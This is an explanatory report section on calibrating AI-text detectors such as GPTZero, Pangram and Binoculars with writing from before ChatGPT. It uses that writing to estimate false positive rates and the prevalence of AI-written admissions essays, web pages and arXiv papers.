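The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 also assumes normally distributed errors, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it performs poorly. Edwards and colleagues suggest resampling both the survey and the validation data instead.

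### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, applied the idea to 7,462 applications submitted to a US public policy master's program between 2020 and 2025. Each application included at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, one day before that year's deadline, so Isley and colleagues treated the first three years as free of AI writing. Because the essays were private, detector vendors are unlikely to have trained on them.

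The study ran every essay through GPTZero and Pangram and counted an applicant as flagged if at least one of their essays was flagged. The number of flagged applicants depends on which detector labels count as a flag.

| Labels counted as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 75.6% |
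| Pangram "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% | 63.0% |

False-flag rates are lower per essay than per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays and the detector can wrongly flag any of them. GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label appeared on 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays from before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues used this label for their main results because it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average. Correcting for so few false flags only lowers the 2025 figure from 56.1% to a minimum of about 56%.

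Pangram's "mixed" label was much less reliable. Pangram gave it to none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, but counting it as a flag on the old admissions essays raised the false positive rate per essay from 0.1% or less to between 1.4% and 2.8%. A university that investigated every "mixed" essay would have questioned 6% to 12% of these applicants, none of whom could have used ChatGPT for more than a day.

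The 2022 figures may also be unreliable. The share of applicants whom Pangram flagged as "AI" or "mixed" rose from 7.2% to 11.9% in one year, too large a rise to be chance. Some applicants may already have used writing software built on earlier language models. If so, not all the 2022 essays are known negatives, and including them overstates the false positive rate. An operator with several years of archives can drop the last year with little loss.

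The results also depended on how Isley and colleagues prepared the text. They had GPT-5 nano, a small language model, remove headers, formatting and the essay prompts so that the detectors would judge only the applicant's own words. This changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from "AI" to something else. A careless cleaning program could have shifted labels toward "AI" by rephrasing human sentences, so the researchers compared each essay with its original character by character and reviewed about 1,200 doubtful cases by hand. The false positive rate carries over only if the operator prepares old and new documents in the same way.

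The archive can't provide the detectors' sensitivity. Isley and colleagues say they cannot meaningfully estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they don't know which applicants used AI. If GPTZero caught 80% of the applicants who used AI, the true share in 2025 would be about 70%. The shares of essays given GPTZero's and Pangram's main labels differ by ten percentage points that year. Both detectors rarely flagged the old essays, so false positives can't explain the gap. Either Pangram missed more AI-written essays or it gave the "mixed" label to essays that GPTZero labeled "AI".

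*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) compared 3,000 essays from the 2021–2022 admissions cycle with 3,000 from 2023–2024, using GPTZero's estimated probability that an essay was entirely human. Among personal statements, 2.7% scored below 0.5 in the first cycle and 12.3% in the second, which gives a lower bound of about 10% for generative AI use in the later cycle.

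The researchers had expected the old essays to score close to 1, but the median was 0.83. Their earlier check of GPTZero on five human essays from their own files had given a median of 0.93. The archive was a better guide because it was larger and its essays were by actual applicants.

### Non-native writers of English

Archives of text written before generative AI provide direct evidence on one of the oldest disputes about detectors, whether they are biased against people writing in a second language. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review concerned with medical students, concluded that they are, as did a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Across six experimental studies, the median false positive rate was 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers.

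Isley and colleagues found no such difference. GPTZero's false positive rate on the essays from before ChatGPT was no higher for international applicants, or for people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English test, than for others.

That result is strong evidence against a large bias in this setting. If GPTZero had wrongly flagged 55.7% of essays by non-native writers, nearly all of those applicants would have had at least one flag, and the flag rate for all applicants could not have stayed near 1%. The result is weaker evidence against a small bias, because only 1,580 applicants in all six years reported a language score. If half of them applied before ChatGPT and GPTZero flagged 0.8% of those, it flagged about six people. Twice that rate would mean about 13, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

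Both findings may be right, because the detectors and the writers differ. Some early detectors relied heavily on how predictable a text is, and someone with a limited English vocabulary writes predictable sentences. Isley and colleagues used GPTZero 3.9. Their applicants were seeking places on a competitive program and could revise their essays for weeks, unlike someone writing in an examination. A school with many students still learning English can't assume the admissions result holds for them, but it can test the detector on its own coursework from before generative AI.

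The archive also helps interpret differences between groups today. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Because its flag rates for applicants from before ChatGPT were similar in both groups, most of this gap probably reflects a difference in AI use, although the detector could still miss more AI text in one group than the other.

Spies and colleagues also reported that essays by visa holders scored about nine points lower on GPTZero's probability of human authorship. They analysed this difference only for 2023–2024, so it could reflect AI use, bias or both. Their 2021–2022 sample included 84 visa holders, whose essays could have helped to distinguish AI use from bias.

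### False positives on five million web pages

The largest use of known negatives so far is the web study by Visokay and colleagues. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes regular copies of the public web, has released 71 snapshots since January 2019. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text and used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as known negatives. They assumed those snapshots contained a negligible amount of text from earlier models such as GPT-3. Any such text would have led them to overstate the false positive rate and understate the later amount of AI text.

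Detectors whose thresholds were each set to give a 1% false positive rate on human text from benchmarks had much higher false positive rates on real web pages.

| English-language pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| – .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| – .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| – .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| – 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
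| – 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Bilingual pages (English and another language) | 28.5% | 2.8% |

An analyst who assumed the benchmark's 1% false positive rate and a sensitivity of 0.72 would have concluded that 39% of bilingual pages from before ChatGPT were AI-generated. False flags clustered on particular websites, and Visokay and colleagues suspect Open Pangram was reacting to site templates rather than prose. Benchmarks of essays and news articles contain few menus, cookie notices or product lists.

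To check that the flags on old pages were false, they ran Pangram 4, the commercial version, on a random sample of 20,100 of these pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. If the old pages had contained much machine text, Pangram 4 should have found some of it.

A detector's threshold can keep false positives low on new text when that text resembles the benchmark used to set it. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for mathematical papers, with a threshold set to give a 0.01% false positive rate on a calibration pool. It flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of ordinary prose in papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021 on the preprint server arXiv. By August 2026, it flagged 17.6% of proofs. Hardly any of that increase can be false flags unless mathematicians have changed how they write. The prevalence among proofs is at least 17.6%,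 and probably higher because no detector catches everything.

### Sensitivity from benchmarks

Web pages from before generative AI contain no AI text, so they can't show how much of it a detector misses. Visokay and colleagues therefore had to estimate sensitivity from collections of labelled AI text. They left out any collection that overlapped with a detector's training data. Open Pangram was trained on part of a collection called EditLens and did almost perfectly on the rest of it. Its sensitivity on wholly AI-generated English text was 0.899 with EditLens included and 0.725 without. Including EditLens would have lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth, because sensitivity is in the denominator of the correction.

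Across the remaining collections, Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and Binoculars' ranged from 0.36 to 0.73. Open Pangram's sensitivity to text in other languages was only 0.363, measured on text from 2023 models in a handful of languages that did not include French, Spanish or Japanese. The correction for non-English pages therefore divides by little more than a third, which nearly triples any error in the share flagged.

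### Agreement between the detectors

The statistical model also relies on agreement between the two detectors on English pages, so it assumes conditional independence. The old pages allow a direct test of that assumption for human-written pages. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. The false positives of Open Pangram and Binoculars are therefore unrelated for practical purposes.

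Their misses are related, however. In a benchmark of 2,891 AI-written texts, both detectors flagged 1,670, compared with 1,512 expected under independence.

Visokay and colleagues kept Pangram 4 out of the model because its misses overlapped much more with Open Pangram's, so including it would have made the model's interval too narrow. On that benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. They had already discarded two other detectors because the ones they kept did better.

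### The estimate and the assumption behind it

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of eligible pages contained text that AI had written or revised in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. The overall share was close to zero before 2022.

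That interval is valid only if the detectors' error rates after 2021 matched the researchers' assumptions. The archive ends when AI text begins, and a later rise in flags could have more than one cause. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 4.5% flags 20% of pages one year and 22% the next. If its error rates stayed the same, the prevalence of AI text rose from 22% to about 25%. But the prevalence could also have stayed at 22% while the sensitivity rose to 84%, for example because websites switched to a language model whose writing is easier to detect.

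Visokay and colleagues allowed each detector's sensitivity and false positive rate to change once, after 2021, and then held them constant. They also tried other assumptions.

| Assumption about the period after 2021 | Estimated prevalence, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Error rates shift once (published estimate) | 23.6% |
| Error rates shift once, all 15 versions of the model | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| Error rates do not change | 27.7% |
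| False positive rate can drift from snapshot to snapshot | 9% to 22% |
| Error rates shift once, prevalence has no trend over time | 5.2% |

The versions with no shift and no trend fitted the data much worse, so they can be set aside. The version with a drifting false positive rate can't be, because it fitted about as well as a single shift, though the researchers tried it only on a smaller sample. When the false positive rate can change freely, it can account for the late rise in flags, so the estimate depends on how much drift the analyst allows. Visokay and colleagues therefore describe the final level as conditional on a single change. A single change is a strong assumption for sensitivity, because detection rates fell abruptly in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests when GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer came out.

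Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, although it caught at least a third of the AI text in most benchmarks. Either Binoculars misses nearly all the AI text now on the web, or many of Open Pangram's recent flags are false. The fitted model matches the first explanation, which is more likely because Open Pangram's flags were rare before ChatGPT and rose steeply afterwards. But this means that the 23.6% estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, so it could still be off.

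The second detail suggests that the prevalence estimate is too low. The published diagnostics imply that the model estimated Open Pangram's sensitivity on English pages at 97% or more before 2022 and about 93% afterwards, well above the 72.5% from benchmarks outside its training data. If sensitivity were 72.5% and the false positive rate were still 4.5%, the same flags would mean that roughly 43% of English-only pages contained AI text, not 33%. The shared misses may partly explain the high sensitivity estimates, since they make detectors look more sensitive than they are. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the prevalence estimate downwards but have not measured by how much.

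Running Pangram 4 on 20,000 random pages from August 2026 would be a partial remedy. Its false positive rate on pages from before generative AI was about 0.01%, so the share it flagged would be a lower bound on the share that is AI-generated, with almost no correction needed for false positives. Visokay and colleagues ran it only on the older pages and benchmarks because its maker charges by the word.

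The choice of pages matters about as much as the statistics. The Pew Research Center's figure for English pages was 10%. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they included pages with little text, as Pew did. They write that this range brackets Pew's figure, but 10% is below it, so something other than the choice of pages must explain part of the difference.

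### Estimating the AI share from word frequencies

Some researchers estimate the AI share of a whole collection from its vocabulary, without classifying each text. The best-known method, which Liang and colleagues published in 2024, measures how often certain words occur in known human text and in known AI text, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the word frequencies in the collection.

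When only one word is counted, the calculation is the Rogan and Gladen correction again. Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 2 of every 1,000 human abstracts and 40 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it occurs in 10 of every 1,000 new abstracts, the estimated AI share is (10 − 2) ÷ (40 − 2), or about 21%. The word acts as a weak detector, with a sensitivity of 4% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. That is too weak to justify accusing an individual author, but combining many words over thousands of abstracts can give a precise estimate for the collection.

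The estimate is wrong if the human authors in the collection use the words more often than those in the reference text. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, on the ground that many were AI-generated. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied an adjective-counting version of the method to titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022. It estimated that 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers were AI-generated, though almost none were at that time. Pangram flagged none of these papers. The same error would occur in the example above if reviews had always used "pivotal" in 7 abstracts per 1,000.

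Without the archive, anyone comparing the two groups would have concluded that reviews were far more often AI-written, even though part of the difference came from the ordinary vocabulary of reviews. Elazar and Antoniak used the old rates to correct each group's later estimates separately.

| Computer science papers estimated to be AI-generated | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, from word frequencies (corrected) | 12.9% | 28.2% |
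| Reviews, from Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, from word frequencies (corrected) | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Other papers, from Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Reviews had a higher rate of AI-generated papers than other papers did by both methods. This partly supports arXiv's reasoning, but the other papers are so much more numerous that they include almost six times as many AI-generated ones. The word-based figure was higher than Pangram's in 2023 and lower in 2025, which could happen if newer models use fewer of the adjectives on the list, or if authors have learned to delete them. Pangram's figure for reviews is also imprecise, because Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on only 100 papers a month, most of which were not reviews.

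Word frequencies therefore have the same limitation as detectors. Analysts can learn from the archive how people used to write, but they still have to know what AI-written text looks like this year. One advantage is that anyone can see which words drive the estimate and check whether they became more common for another reason, such as a new research topic.

### Whether people now write more like chatbots

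All these corrections assume that people still write as they did before 2022. But people now read a great deal of machine-written prose, and some may have picked up its style without using a chatbot. If so, the false positive rate measured on the older text is lower than today's.

The evidence found on this point is indirect. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracks the long dash, which chatbots favour, in papers on the medical preprint server medRxiv. The dash became more common after ChatGPT's release, but essentially only in papers whose authors declared AI use. In 2025, it appeared in 24.6% of papers whose authors explicitly declared no AI use and in about 20% of those whose authors made no declaration.

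If authors in general had absorbed the habit, the dash should have spread in the other papers too. It did not, which is mild evidence against a general drift. But only 57 papers declared no AI use, so their true share could be from 15% to 37%. Authors who used AI without declaring it may also have removed the dashes, which are the best-known sign of a chatbot. And the use of one punctuation mark is weak evidence about vocabulary or sentence structure, which detectors also respond to.

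A drift in style would harm individuals much more than it would distort estimates of prevalence. In the admissions study, GPTZero's high-confidence label appeared on 29.4% of the essays from 2025. If its false positive rate had risen from 0.3% to 3% since 2022, the floor on the share of AI-written essays would fall only from about 29% to 27%, but about one flag in 14 would be wrong instead of one in 140.

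Universities could measure the drift because they still collect human writing under supervision. Essays that students type this year in an examination hall, on computers without internet access, are known negatives. Their style differs from that of coursework, so a university would need to compare them with examination essays from before 2022. If a detector flagged the new essays noticeably more often than the old ones, the archive would no longer be a reliable guide to the detector's false positive rate on current writing.
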